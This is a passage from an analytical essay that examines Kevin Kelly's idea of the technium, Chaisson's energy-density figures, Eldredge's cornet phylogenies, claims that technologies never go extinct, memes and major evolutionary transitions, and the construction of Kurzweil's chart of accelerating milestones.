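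Quiggin reposted the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, because he thought it already contained the analysis needed now to understand AI's effects on growth. In his new subtitle, he says that superhuman AI is twenty years away, like fusion power. The argument about elasticity does not depend on that forecast. AI raises the elasticity to the extent that it lets computers take over work that people used to do, since buyers then have many more reasons to spend money on computing. Progress will be as slow as before in tasks that computers still cannot do, or that people do not want them to do, and those tasks will take up a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper.

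## Kelly's account of technology as an outgrowth of life

Kelly claims that technology as a whole behaves like a living system and extends trends older than life, so his argument depends much less on rates of growth than Kurzweil's does.

### The technium as one system

In *What Technology Wants*, Kelly (2010) uses the word "technium" for everything that human minds have made, including machines, software, art, law and social institutions. The technium includes the patent system, for example, as well as the technologies patented under it. Kelly rejected the word "culture" because it does not convey how inventions lead to further inventions.

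He treats all this as one system because its parts depend on one another. For example, people need saws to make hammer handles and hammers to make saw blades. In *Technium Unbound*, a talk in the Long Now Foundation's series on long-term thinking, Kelly (2014) describes how Thomas Thwaites tried to build an electric toaster from raw materials. Thwaites smelted ore in his backyard and cast the plastic case himself. His toaster cost about $2,000, compared with about $30 for one in a shop, and worked for thirty seconds.

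A system can also have properties that its parts lack. A bee lives for about six weeks and cannot regulate its own temperature, but a hive stays at a steady temperature and retains information for years. None of the molecules in a living cell is itself alive. Kelly infers that the technium may likewise have tendencies that nobody would find by studying one invention at a time.

Kelly also thinks the technium has a little autonomy. He looks for signs of self-repair, self-defense, self-maintenance, control over goals and self-improvement, and acknowledges that no technology has them all. For example, communication networks can repair themselves but do not reproduce, while computer viruses reproduce but do not improve themselves. In 2014 he compared the technium to a planet-sized mushroom.

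Kelly has strong evidence for the technium's interdependence but only weak evidence for its autonomy. He reports that researchers cannot find the cause of a few percent of the errors in network traffic, and concludes that the technium is "whispering to itself". But any network of that size would produce some errors that nobody can trace.

### What "wants" means

Kelly uses the technium's "wants" to mean its tendencies, and he does not believe that it is conscious. He compares these tendencies to a bacterium drifting toward food and to water pressing against a dam. He also describes PR2, a robot programmed to find a power socket when its battery runs low. Before its makers perfected the software, one robot kept plugging itself in when its battery was full, and another drove off with its cord trailing.

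Only the bacteria in these comparisons behave as they do because of natural selection. They drift toward food because ancestors that did so left more descendants, while water runs downhill because of gravity. Kelly says that the technium, like every living system, wants to perpetuate itself. But natural selection needs a population of competitors, and there is only one technium, so it cannot have acquired this urge as bacteria did. Companies, designs and technical standards do compete, and their competition may push the whole system in some direction. That makes the technium more like the water than the bacteria. Kelly's argument that some inventions are inevitable also relies on the water comparison.

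### From galaxies to machines

Kelly traces these tendencies back to the Big Bang. According to the second law of thermodynamics, total disorder, which physicists call entropy, does not decrease. Some systems still maintain or build up their own structure by drawing on a flow of energy and leaving more disorder around them. Kelly calls these systems extropic. His 2010 book spells the underlying quality "exotropy", adapting a term from the philosopher Max More. The book illustrates how much it takes to sustain such order with an eagle that eats 100 trout in a year. The trout eat 10,000 grasshoppers, which eat a million blades of grass.

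In Kelly's account, the universe expanded faster than its matter could cool to an even temperature, which left differences that could drive flows of energy. Matter gathered into galaxies and stars, stars made heavier elements, and planets formed. On Earth, chemistry gave rise to life, life to minds, and minds to technology. In his 2007 piece for Edge, Kelly described extropic systems as "near-equilibrium", but the book's phrase, "persistent disequilibrium", is more accurate, because a cell that reaches equilibrium with its surroundings is dead.

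Every step in this chain is consistent with the second law, but the law does not explain why the steps happened. Kelly says exotropy can be thought of as a force in its own right. Yet gravity explains how galaxies formed, and natural selection explains how living things adapted. He identifies no additional force that acts in both cases.

He also has no way to measure exotropy. In *Extropy*, an essay on The Technium, he says that it resembles information but is not identical to it, and he distinguishes information as a quantity of bits from information as a meaningful signal. He prefers the second meaning, but his estimates count bits. He supposes that each of 10^30 microbes carries one new bit through mutation, which gives the living world about 10^29 bytes. Digital storage held about 5 × 10^20 bytes and was growing by 66 percent a year, so at that rate it would catch up in about 38 years.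 But most mutations do not help the organism, and many stored files are copies. The totals are therefore poor measures of order in either Kelly's sense or Kurzweil's.

### Energy density

Kelly takes his numbers for the whole chain from the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, who measures how much energy flows through each gram of a system per second. The figures below come from *From Slumber to the Fires of Computation*, on The Technium, which took them from Chaisson's book *Cosmic Evolution* (2001). The last column converts them to watts per kilogram.

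| System | Ergs per second per gram | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxy | 10^−1 | 0.00001 |
| Star | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Plants | 10^3 | 0.1 |
| Animal body | 10^4 | 1 |
| Human brain | 10^5 | 10 |
| Car | 10^6 | 100 |
| Boeing 747 | 10^7 | 1,000 |
| Jet fighter | 10^8 | 10,000 |
| Pentium chip | 10^11 | 10 million |

Stars rank below plants because a star is so massive that its average gram releases very little energy. Kelly leaves out bombs and other explosions because they cannot last, and calls the computer chip the most energetically active thing in the known universe.

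The chip's figure is almost certainly too high. The silicon in a Pentium II weighed roughly a quarter of a gram, so at 10 million watts per kilogram it would have given off about 2,500 watts, as much as an electric kettle. It gave off 30 to 40 watts. The corrected figure is around 10^9 ergs per second per gram, which still puts the chip at the top of the table. But a chip works only as part of a computer. In his 2014 talk, Kelly put most organisms at ten watts per kilogram or less and said that data servers run at almost the same rate. That puts a whole server near a brain, at about a millionth of the table's figure for a chip.

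Solis (2023), in *Reexamining “Free Energy Rate Density” as a Complexity Metric*, argues that the measure does not track complexity even among living things. By Chaisson's figures, a common soil bacterium can reach 10^7, compared with 1.5 × 10^5 for the human brain. Chaisson replies that his figures show only general trends, and that this bacterium spends long periods dormant. Solis answers that E. coli, at 10^6, also has a higher value than the brain but forms no dormant spores. Chaisson's figures also include wasted energy, so a more efficient system can look less complex.

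Kelly treats rising energy density as evidence of rising efficiency, but a chip that does the same work on half the power has become more efficient while its energy density has fallen. Kelly also wants Chaisson's measure to represent "exotropy", his replacement for the technical term "negentropy", although Chaisson, in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, contrasts energy flow with both information content and the production of negentropy. The figures suggest that many systems that appeared later in cosmic history use energy more intensely, but they do not show that these systems contain more order.

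### The seventh kingdom and its transitions

Biologists often sort life into six kingdoms: archaea, bacteria, protists (mostly single-celled organisms such as amoebas), fungi, plants and animals. Kelly adds the technium as a seventh, which branches off from the animals through the human mind. He notes some differences between the technium and the other kingdoms, claiming for example that technologies almost never go extinct. He defines a kingdom as a group of species that share a biochemical blueprint, but a hammer and an alphabet don't share one, so "kingdom" is a loose analogy. His better argument for continuity is about how life and technology organize information.

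Kelly starts from eight major transitions in evolution that the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry identified. Replicating molecules formed populations, then joined into chromosomes. DNA and proteins took over from RNA. Cells acquired nuclei, sexual reproduction replaced cloning in many lineages, and single cells gave rise to many-celled organisms. Some animals then formed colonies, and primate societies developed language. Kelly adds five transitions of his own: writing and mathematical notation, printing, the scientific method, mass production and global communication. Language links the two lists as the last biological transition and the first technological one.

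Language is a persuasive link between the biological and technological steps. Before language, most of what an animal learned died with it, and afterward people could pass on what they knew to anyone who understood them. The later steps are less like the biological ones. Kelly observes that each biological transition changed the unit that reproduces. For example, the ancestors of the cells in a human body lived and reproduced alone, but those cells now depend on the body. Printing changed how people stored and spread information, but readers did not become parts of a larger organism. Mass production fits worst because it is mainly a way to organize materials and work.

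### Thirteen tendencies, applied to the camera

Kelly writes that "technology wants what life wants" and lists thirteen things that both want more of. He offers counts for some of them. Microsoft Windows grew about tenfold in thirteen years, to 50 million lines of code, and a modern jet engine has over 22,000 parts, compared with several hundred in the first prototype. Such counts are only a rough guide to complexity, because a longer program may just be badly written. Kelly admits that nobody can say whether a Boeing 747 is more complex than a cucumber.

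He uses the camera to illustrate specialization and ubiquity. The table below takes it through the whole list.

| Tendency | The camera's history |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Early portraits needed minutes of light; a phone needs a fraction of a second |
| Opportunity | Photography led to photojournalism, cinema and medical imaging |
| Emergence | Billions of cameras together create a public record that no single camera could |
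| Complexity | A box with a lens became a sensor with millions of elements, plus software |
| Diversity | Manufacturers offer far more designs than in 1885, when the first film camera appeared |
| Specialization | Some cameras work only underwater, in space or in infrared, but phones reversed part of the trend |
| Ubiquity | Most adults now carry one |
| Freedom | Witnesses can record police misconduct, and governments can watch citizens |
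| Mutualism | Photo-sharing sites need cameras, and people buy better cameras to use the sites |
| Beauty | No agreed measure exists |
| Sentience | Cameras detect faces and adjust their focus, though nothing suggests that they feel anything |
| Structure | Files record the time and place of a picture, and software can search them |
| Evolvability | A software update can improve a camera after its sale |

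The camera fits most of the list but, like the smartphone, doesn't fit specialization well. Kelly wrote in 2010 that general-purpose cameras made up a shrinking share of the total. Yearly shipments of standalone digital cameras then fell from about 120 million to under 10 million in the early 2020s, as phones replaced them. Kelly had noticed that computers were absorbing other devices, but he called this convergence temporary. Doorbell and dashboard cameras, which are built for specific uses, partly support his view.

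He proposes judging technologies by this list. The more of these traits a technology shows, he argues, the more inevitable it is and the better it serves people. His example is mechanized farming, which he finds increased efficiency, complexity, opportunity, structure, sentience and specialization, but not diversity or beauty. He concludes that it was inevitable, and expects smaller, more varied and more automated farms to develop on top of it.

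But Kelly gives no rule for weighing one tendency against another. Land mines became more complex, diverse, specialized and widespread over the twentieth century, so they would score fairly well on a simple count. The obvious objection is that they kill people and make land unusable. Freedom and opportunity come closest to capturing that objection, but Kelly's list gives them no more weight than specialization.

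### Raising the technium

Kelly thinks these tendencies still leave people with something to do. In the Edge piece, he compares the technium to a child of humanity. Parents cannot supervise their children forever, so they try to give them values that will guide them in unforeseen situations, and then let them go. He wants people to treat the technium the same way as it becomes more autonomous.

Kelly thinks people must work out what they value, learn how to build those values into large systems, and accept the risk of giving up some control. He considers the first task the hardest because new technologies keep changing people's ideas of what a human being is.

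The comparison with parenting has merit because strict control relies on rules, and no list of rules covers every case. But parents have a large advantage, because a child inherits much the same capacity for affection, shame and sympathy as they have. When the child leaves home, other adults and the law still limit what it can do. The technium has no such inheritance, and there is no society of older techniums to restrain it. Kelly's definition also makes it unclear where the parent ends and the child begins, because if law and philosophy belong to the technium, many of the values that people would teach it are already part of it.

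### Kelly and Kurzweil compared

| | Kelly | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | Ideas, which devices embody | Information that fits a purpose, carried by one method after another |
| What he measures | Many separate trends, including energy density, numbers of parts and variety of products | Mainly the speed and price of computing, and the time between major events |
| Merger of humans and machines | Possible, but not necessary to the argument | The fifth of his six epochs, and his reason for expecting civilization to remain human |
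| Threshold ahead | More transitions, none of them final | The Singularity, in 2045 |

In 2010, Kelly called people the "reproductive organs of technology" because they make and spread it. He expected human bodies to stay roughly the same size even with intense genetic engineering, but he does take the remaking of human beings seriously. In 2007 he thought humanity might divide into several species, and that no issue would be more divisive.

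The disagreement about a threshold comes partly from how much each man infers from computing power. Kelly expected the world's connected machines to exceed the combined brains of humanity by 2040, counting transistors and links. He said that people like Kurzweil would conclude that a new brain had arrived. Kelly himself held that size alone does not make a system autonomous, intelligent or conscious. His version is therefore more cautious than Kurzweil's. It is also harder to refute, because he gives no unit or date for most of the tendencies he describes.

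### What Kelly changed by 2026

Kelly reviewed his 1994 book, *Out of Control*, in *Still Out of Control*, which he published on The Technium in 2021 and updated in May 2026. He retracts nothing except typographical errors. He still holds that the best way to make something complex is to build it from simpler things that already work, and the newsletter version of the review adds Wikipedia as an example of bottom-up success. He regrets the title, which suggests a loss of control, and some omissions. He had planned a chapter on the economy, and now thinks he should have covered news and social networks. He would also give several chapters to neural networks, which the book mentions only briefly.

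In his 2010 book, Kelly bet that most technology would stay simple, with a thin layer of very complex devices on top. When Cooperman asked him in 2023 whether he still thought so, he replied that the world seemed to be moving toward another of his scenarios, in which everything becomes more complex without limit.

In the 2026 essay, Kelly calls neural networks, including large language models, the "prime example of bottom-up, distributed, decentralized, emergent systems". He had already made this claim about neural networks in an earlier version on The Technium, which does not mention language models, so he did not invent it to fit the success of chatbots. Toohey (2026), in *Kevin Kelly rereads his big weird book from 1994*, reports that Kelly sees language models as proof of his thesis.

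Language models support part of Kelly's account. Nobody writes out the rules by which a language model answers a question. Training adjusts billions of numbers in small steps, and the model's abilities come from all of them working together. The term "decentralized" is harder to defend. An ant responds to what is near it and receives no score for the colony's performance, whereas a language model's developer chooses an objective, computes the error for the whole network, and uses that error to correct every part. The training text came from millions of people who did not coordinate with one another, but the training itself is highly centralized.

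Kelly also lists what has not changed since 1994. There is still no working measure of complexity, nobody knows how to program an evolutionary system to improve its own way of evolving, and as of May 2026 he thought an AI able to make itself smarter was close but had not arrived. He adds that no decent theory explains why exotropic systems endure and grow. This is a large concession, because his 2010 book used exotropy to connect galaxies, living things and machines. Without such a theory, the word describes a resemblance among them but leaves open whether they share a cause.

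## Whether technology evolves as living things do

Life and technology could change by the same mechanism even if no single force links galaxies, living things and machines. This would require variation, inheritance and selection to work at least roughly the same way in artifacts as in organisms. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from cornets, brass instruments that resemble short trumpets.

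### Variation by design

New variants of living things arise mostly from copying errors in DNA, which occur whether or not they would help the organism. In *Material Cultural Evolution*, a 2004 interview with Belinda Barnet, the American paleontologist Niles Eldredge contrasted this with how inventors work. An instrument maker thinks up a variant for a purpose, so variation and selection happen in one step. Eldredge, who owns more than 500 cornets, could not confidently name any useful accident in the history of their design.

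A defender of the analogy can reply that trial and error still happens, but in the inventor's head. Eldredge grants that stray ideas, most of which an inventor discards at once, resemble mutations. Some inventors also search almost blindly. Thomas Edison's team tried thousands of plant fibers as lamp filaments before settling on bamboo. Variation in technology therefore ranges from nearly blind to carefully planned, while biological mutations are never planned.

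Designers can also abandon an existing design. Evolution generally modifies structures that organisms already have, whereas engineers did not arrive at the transistor by modifying vacuum tubes. The lasting exponential growth that Kurzweil describes depends on such replacements, yet they are the part of technological history that least resembles natural selection. The closest biological parallel may be the merger that gave complex cells their mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, but such mergers are extremely rare.

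### Inheritance and the cornet study

Biologists reconstruct family trees from shared features. All mammals have hair, most bear live young, and some of those raise their young in a pouch. Each group fits inside a larger one because animals pass their features to their offspring and hardly ever to unrelated species.

Eldredge tested whether cornets fit this pattern. He scored 36 of them on 17 features, such as the position of the bell, and ran the data through the program he used for trilobites, a group of extinct sea animals. The program produced flat lines from which many instruments arose at once, rather than neatly forking branches.

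In 2007 Eldredge and Ilya Tëmkin published another analysis, of 39 cornets. *Cornets* (2013), a post on a blog about evolutionary networks, quotes their method. They built one tree by neighbor-joining, which works from overall similarity, and others by maximum parsimony, which looks for the tree that needs the fewest changes. They used a separate program to search for sideways links between branches. They then added these links to the neighbor-joining tree, keeping only those supported by at least one feature in the shortest parsimony trees. In the resulting network, one cornet could take features from several earlier designs.

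The sideways links exist because makers copied one another. Around 1855, for example, the Paris maker Antoine Courtois moved the bell from the right of the valves to the left, which gave players a better grip. Other makers soon did the same, even on cheap cornets that still had an older type of valve, so an old line of instruments acquired a feature from a newer one.

The post's author doubts that anyone else could repeat the procedure. The complaint is fair, since the method combines several analyses with the researchers' own rule for discarding links. But patents, advertisements and dated cornets also show the copying without any program, so the general pattern is much more certain than any particular link. That pattern may also vary between crafts. The same 2007 paper presented the history of the Baltic psaltery, a plucked string instrument, as an ordinary tree, although Tëmkin and two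 other researchers later reworked it as a network.

Kelly reprinted the cornet network in *What Technology Wants*. In a passage that Collins quotes in *The evolution of cornets*, Kelly accepts that most blending in the technium happens sideways, between lineages, and that inventors even take traits from "extinct" designs. Technology can still count as evolving, because bacteria also pass genes to distant relatives, and microbes were the only life on Earth for much of life's history. But sideways blending makes Kelly's seventh kingdom harder to defend, because a kingdom is a branch of an evolutionary tree.

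### A family tree of AI models

Thirty-nine cornets are a small sample, but Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million AI models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Developers often fine-tune a model, or train it further for a narrower use, and the site's data link many fine-tuned models to their parent models. One IBM language model had 146 descendants over several generations.

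The researchers treated each model's metadata, such as its license, languages and task, as its DNA, and measured how similar the wording was between pairs of models. They left out models that merge several parents, so each remaining model had only one, as in asexual reproduction. Models from the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent.

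If mutations were random, siblings would resemble their parent more than each other. Suppose a parent has 100 traits and each child changes ten at random. Each child shares 90 traits with the parent, but two siblings share only about 81, because they mostly change different traits. If both children make the same ten changes, they share all 100 traits with each other and still only 90 with the parent. Laufer and colleagues conclude that the mutations are "fast and directed". For example, licenses drifted from restrictive to permissive, sometimes in breach of the parent's terms, and models that supported many languages gave way to models that supported only English.

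This fits Eldredge's account of deliberate variation, but the metadata only describe a model. A model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which the comparison did not include. Two developers who publish with the same software may get similar labels for different models. The study is therefore good evidence about how people adapt, license and present models, but weaker evidence about how the models' abilities evolve.

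### Selection and dependence on makers

Selection is the easiest of the three conditions to find in technology. Cornet manufacturers concentrated on a few models because the tools for each one were expensive, and buyers wanted the models that their friends or famous musicians played. For most of the instrument's history, two or three basic models dominated the market. Then, around 1900, the leading Victorian designs almost disappeared in the United States, and makers there introduced many new ones, most of which also soon vanished. Eldredge found no war, slump or new manufacturing method that could explain this. He thinks people wanted something modern for the new century.

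Fashion can drive evolution, as when peahens' preferences shaped the peacock's tail. But fashion also makes success in the market poor evidence that a design works better, and Kurzweil's idea of order requires designs to get better at serving a purpose.

Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed in 1972 that species also stay much the same for long periods and then change in bursts. *Contrasting modes of cultural evolution*, a study of looms and languages, finds bursts in the history of looms and cites others in programming languages and the sizes of ships. Eldredge warns against inferring a common cause for the two patterns. Species tend to stay stable because their populations live in many different environments, so selection seldom pushes them all the same way. Cornets stayed stable largely because of manufacturing costs and buyers' habits.

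Like Asa Gray's boats, cornets cannot reproduce. Samuel Butler answered this objection in *Erewhon* by pointing out that red clover needs bumblebees to reproduce, yet nobody concludes that it has no reproductive system. Viruses also depend on the machinery of the cells they infect. But the pollen a bee carries already contains the clover's genes, whereas an instrument maker supplies the skill, the tools and the reason for making another cornet. One craftsman who restored Eldredge's instruments learned that skill in a five-year apprenticeship in Germany. Eldredge told Barnet that the information in plans and finished instruments "just sits there" until people use it.

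### Whether technologies go extinct

Kelly claims that technologies, unlike species, almost never go extinct. In *Immortal Technologies*, on The Technium, he reports that about 5,000 American hobbyists make more than a million new stone arrowheads and spear points a year, and that firms still make new valves and pistons for Stanley steam cars. He also took a page of farm tools from an 1898 mail-order catalog and found every item for sale new on the web. He allowed a few exceptions. Nobody knows the recipe for Greek fire, an incendiary weapon, and he counted the quipu, the Inca system of records in knotted string, as nearly lost. (Scholars can in fact read the numbers on many quipus.)

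By the time he repeated the claim on American public radio, the exceptions had gone. NPR's *Tools Never Die Waddaya Mean Never* (2011) tells how the science journalist Robert Krulwich promised to find an extinct technology within half an hour. He tried carbon paper, Paleolithic hammers and several pages of old farm tools, found that somebody still made all of them, and asked listeners for help. He chose three of their suggestions:

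- the corvus, a spiked bridge that Roman sailors dropped onto enemy ships
- the ferrite cores that served as memory in early computers and jukeboxes
- radium suppositories

In *Technologies Don't Go Extinct*, another post on The Technium, Kelly describes answering with gangplanks, ferrite cores made for other uses, and modern devices for rectal radiotherapy. Krulwich conceded, though Kelly acknowledged that whether these were the same species might be "a game of semantics".

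Whether a technology has gone extinct depends on how broadly it is defined. Kelly counts technologies by broad family and living things by species, which makes technology look more durable than it is. A gangplank has no spike, and no navy uses one to storm enemy ships, so calling it a surviving corvus is like calling a sparrow a surviving dinosaur. Biologists do classify birds as dinosaurs, but they also say that Tyrannosaurus is extinct. Individual designs do disappear. Eldredge, who had heard the claim from Kelly, said that most of the experimental American cornets from before the First World War had never gone back into production, and called this true extinction. *A cultural diffusion model for the rise and fall of programming languages* (Valverde and Solé, 2015) likewise describes some programming languages as extinct, and explains the rise and fall of languages with a simple model in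 which programmers either adopt or decline to adopt the languages that other programmers use.

Some of the technologies Kelly counts as survivors are also barely used. Conservationists class a species as "extinct in the wild" when it lives only in captivity or cultivation. The steam car is in a similar position, because enthusiasts keep it running but hardly anyone needs it for transport. The arrowheads now go mostly to collectors and souvenir shops, though people still use garden hoes for their original purpose. Kelly says that an unbroken chain of knowledge has kept stone toolmaking alive, but according to Eldredge, archaeologists had to experiment for years to rediscover certain Paleolithic techniques, so at least some of these technologies apparently died out and came back.

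Krulwich's contest could not have measured how often technologies die out. A mail-order catalog lists goods popular enough to sell nationwide, and listeners can only nominate inventions that somebody recorded. If a way of weaving baskets died out with a single village five thousand years ago, nobody could have nominated it.

Kelly is right, though, that technologies can return in a way species cannot. Instrument makers have revived the nineteenth-century "shepherd's crook" cornet, which they could copy from old instruments and drawings. The last known passenger pigeon died in the Cincinnati Zoo in 1914, and nobody has managed to bring the species back.

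Kelly presents this durability as a difference between technology and life. It does not rule out selection, which requires only that some variants leave more copies than others. Stone axes, for example, went from an everyday tool to a hobby without disappearing. But technologies can return because people keep the designs outside the objects themselves, in books, museums and memories. This weakens the analogy, since an inventor can use an idea from any period, whereas an animal gets its genes only from its parents. To the extent that Kelly's claim is accurate, then, technology differs from life in its mechanism. The claim does support his view that technology becomes more diverse, since new designs keep arriving while old ones seldom vanish completely.

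### Memes and temes

If people keep designs outside the objects, perhaps the designs evolve rather than the objects. The biologist Richard Dawkins proposed something like this in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), where he coined the word "meme" for a unit of culture that spreads by imitation, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a way of making pots. A meme spreads if people readily copy it, whether or not it benefits them. On this view, the instructions for making a cornet correspond to genes and the cornet to a body, so it no longer matters that cornets cannot reproduce by themselves.

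The British psychologist Susan Blackmore took the idea further in 2008, when she introduced "temes", short for technological memes, as a third replicator after genes and memes. Temes are information that machines copy, vary and select without human help. A video that a computer copies perfectly is still a meme if a person made it and other people decide whether to share it. A program that ranks posts written by other programs comes closer to producing temes, because machines then create the variants and choose among them, though such programs usually rank posts by how people respond.

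Neither memes nor Kelly's species of technology are clearly defined units. Biologists can locate a gene on a stretch of DNA, but nobody can say whether a cornet is one meme or whether its valves, tubing and bell are separate ones. Collins points out that it is also unclear whether Kelly's species is the whole instrument or one of its features. People also often reconstruct what they learn instead of copying it. A cook who enjoys a soup in a restaurant may work out a recipe that differs from the original at almost every step.

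Gray, Greenhill and Ross argue that culture can show descent with modification without any meme-like inheritance. They recommend applying biologists' tree-building methods to cultural data, but warn that cultural histories are often far from treelike. This seems the better course because the data can count against the theory, as when Eldredge's cornets did not form a neat tree.

### Lanier's objection and Kurzweil's reply

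The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, objected to describing evolution, minds and culture as one kind of computation. In his 2000 essay *One Half a Manifesto*, he called this outlook "cybernetic totalism". He argued that software had improved far more slowly than hardware and that evolution had "never found a way to be any speed but very slow", although the outlook might suggest that faster computers would speed up all three processes. He also complained that people who see culture as competing memes can avoid learning much about any particular culture.

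In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) replied to Lanier that evolution has sped up throughout its history, as Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns holds. He called technology "evolution continued indirectly" because evolution produced the species that produced technology. Lanier had remarked that evolution missed the wheel, and Kurzweil answered that evolution produced the people who made wheels.

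Kurzweil estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled every year. His example was speech recognition. In 1985, $5,000 bought a program that knew 1,000 words, and by 2001, $50 bought a more accurate one that knew 100,000. The price per word had fallen by a factor of 10,000 in sixteen years. At Kurzweil's own rate, programmers would have become only about six times as productive, so most of the fall must have had other causes, such as faster processors and a larger market. The enormous improvement in software products counts against Lanier, but the example also supports his point that writing software does not speed up as hardware does.

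Kurzweil's answer about the wheel relies only on the causal sense of "continue". It gives no reason to think that people produce wheels by a process like the one that produced people. Kurzweil also agreed with Lanier that a program could not reach human intelligence just by mutating and selecting candidate solutions, because it would get stuck on one that no small change could improve. He expected engineers to succeed by studying the brain and adapting its methods. His forecast therefore depends on deliberate design and could come true even if technology does not evolve as living things do.

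Kurzweil rejected the label of cybernetic totalist, and he and Lanier agreed that science cannot directly measure subjective experience. They disagreed about whether computers could have such experience. Lanier chose to leave computers outside his "circle of empathy", and Kurzweil asked how he could justify this once they could accurately imitate groups of neurons. Either man could be right about this whether or not technology evolves as living things do.

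### Digital technology as a major transition

Technology could still be a new stage in the organization of life, even if it changes by a different mechanism. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry looked for features that recur in the major transitions of evolution. The table compares one of their standard cases with people's present relationship to digital technology.

| Feature | Mitochondria | People and digital technology |
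|---|---|---|
| Units that could reproduce alone now do so only as part of a larger whole | Their ancestors were free-living bacteria, but mitochondria multiply only inside cells | People can have children without computers |
| The parts divide the work | Mitochondria supply energy, and the rest of the cell makes most of their proteins | Computers store and calculate, and people mostly set the goals |
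| Information passes on in a new way | Most of the bacterial genes were lost or moved to the cell's nucleus | Computers copy text, sound and pictures almost without error |

Not every transition has all of these features. Language, for example, did not merge people into one reproducing body. When parts merge, something has to limit conflict between them, because a part that multiplies for its own benefit can destroy the whole, as cancer cells do.

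In *Information in the Biosphere* (2016), Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp argue that a transition merging biology, technology and society is already under way. Their strongest evidence is the growth and digitization of stored information. In the mid-1980s, digital media held less than 1 percent of the information people stored with technology, and thirty years later they held more than 99 percent. By 2014 the total had reached about 5 × 10^21 bytes, roughly 500 times the space needed to store the genome of every living person once.

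Gillings and colleagues write in their abstract that digital information has reached "a similar magnitude" to the information in the biosphere, but their own figures contradict this. The DNA in all the cells on Earth holds about 1.3 × 10^37 bytes, 2.6 million billion times the digital total. They expect digital storage to catch up in about 110 years, which assumes growth of 38 percent a year, the top of their range. At 30 percent it would take about 135 years. Even if engineers could store one bit in a single atom, matching the DNA total would take about five billion tonnes of silicon. Kelly's rough estimate was only 38 years because he counted one new bit for each microbe instead of its whole genome. Both his totals and theirs consist largely of copies, so they cannot show that the biological and digital systems are merging.

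As evidence of a merger, Gillings and colleagues cite cochlear implants, automated stock trading, computer-controlled power grids and the one in three American marriages that begin online. These are good examples of how people depend on technology in daily life. But a major transition like the one that produced complex cells requires the partners to reproduce together, and the evidence is against this, since the Amish, who use very little digital technology, have far more children than other Americans.

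In 2025 the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked whether humans and AI could become a single evolutionary individual. They argued that as the two grow more dependent on each other, natural selection could begin to act on the combination. This would require these combinations to differ from one another, reproduce and pass on their differences.

Children do not currently inherit AI models from their parents, so selection does not act on people and AI together. A mother passes her mitochondria to her children in the egg, so mitochondria that harm her children also harm their own chances of being passed on. An AI model spreads when people or companies adopt it, and it can spread just as well among people who never have children. Neighbors choose from the same few companies' models, and the companies replace those models many times within one human generation. Selection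 would act on people and AI together if every child received a copy of a parent's AI assistant, including everything it had learned from the parent, and some assistants helped their families raise more children. Those assistants would become more common along with the families.

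## The chart of accelerating milestones

Kurzweil's one piece of evidence that puts life and technology on a single curve is a chart showing major events, from the formation of the Milky Way to the Internet, coming closer and closer together. He published a version in his 2001 essay and several more in his 2005 book, including one titled "Countdown to Singularity".

### How the chart is built

Each point on the chart represents an event. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so the step from 100 years to 1,000 is as long as the step from 1 billion to 10 billion. On these axes, the points lie close to a straight line.

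Kurzweil (2007) recalled in a talk that people had accused him of plotting only events that fit the line. He answered by combining lists that others had made, including ones from the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. He counted fourteen lists in the talk and fifteen in the book. The lists differ on details such as when language began, which scatters the points, but the trend is still easy to see.

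The combined data came from Theodore Modis, who acknowledges their weaknesses. According to *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, only twelve of the fifteen lists were independent. Modis based one list on his own guesses and added the dates to another, which the biochemist Paul Boyer had sent him undated. A biology professor had posted one as a class assignment. Only Sagan's list gave dates for the whole period.

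The lists contained 302 events in total. Modis sorted them into time intervals that get wider the further back they go, looked for clusters, and arrived at 28 milestones. The table shows some of them, with the year 2000 as the present. The last column gives the time until the next milestone as a share of the time until 2000.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone | Share of remaining time |
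|---|---|---|---|
| First multicellular life | 1,045 million | 616 million | 59% |
| First flowering plants | 132 million | 77 million | 59% |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.7 million | 75% |
| Rock art | 35,800 | 16,600 | 46% |
| Wheel and writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
| Renaissance, printing press | 539 | 316 | 59% |
| Industrial revolution | 223 | 123 | 55% |
| Modern physics, cars, radio | 100 | 50 | 50% |
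| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | not known in 2000 | – |

Across all 27 waits, the share averages 53 percent, and it falls between 35 and 75 percent for every wait except the last. That range is narrow given that the waits run from 45 years to 6 billion years.

### Why the points form a line

Let T be the chart's zero date, t the date of an event, and x = T − t the years remaining. Suppose the next event always arrives after a fixed fraction f of the remaining time. Then

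wait = f × x

log(wait) = log(f) + log(x)

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with a slope of one, because the wait falls tenfold whenever x does. Changing the fraction f only moves the line up or down.

The rate of events is one divided by the wait, or 1/(f × (T − t)). This rate grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite at T. If f is one half and an event happens 1,000 years before T, the next ones happen 500, 250 and 125 years before T. Ten events after the first, the wait is about six months, and after twenty it is about four hours. Infinitely many events fit into the 1,000 years.

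T is the date the chart's author chose as the present. If T moves from 2000 to 2100, the share for rock art stays at 46 percent, while the share for modern physics falls from 50 to 25 percent. Billions of years of history therefore fit almost any T near our own time, and only the last few events can be used to test the choice.

Kurzweil calls the pattern exponential, but Andrey Korotayev, a Russian researcher who studies history on the largest scales, points out in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018) that it is hyperbolic. Korotayev finds it odd that Kurzweil printed a graph of y = 1/x a few pages after the chart and did not notice that the two curves have the same shape.

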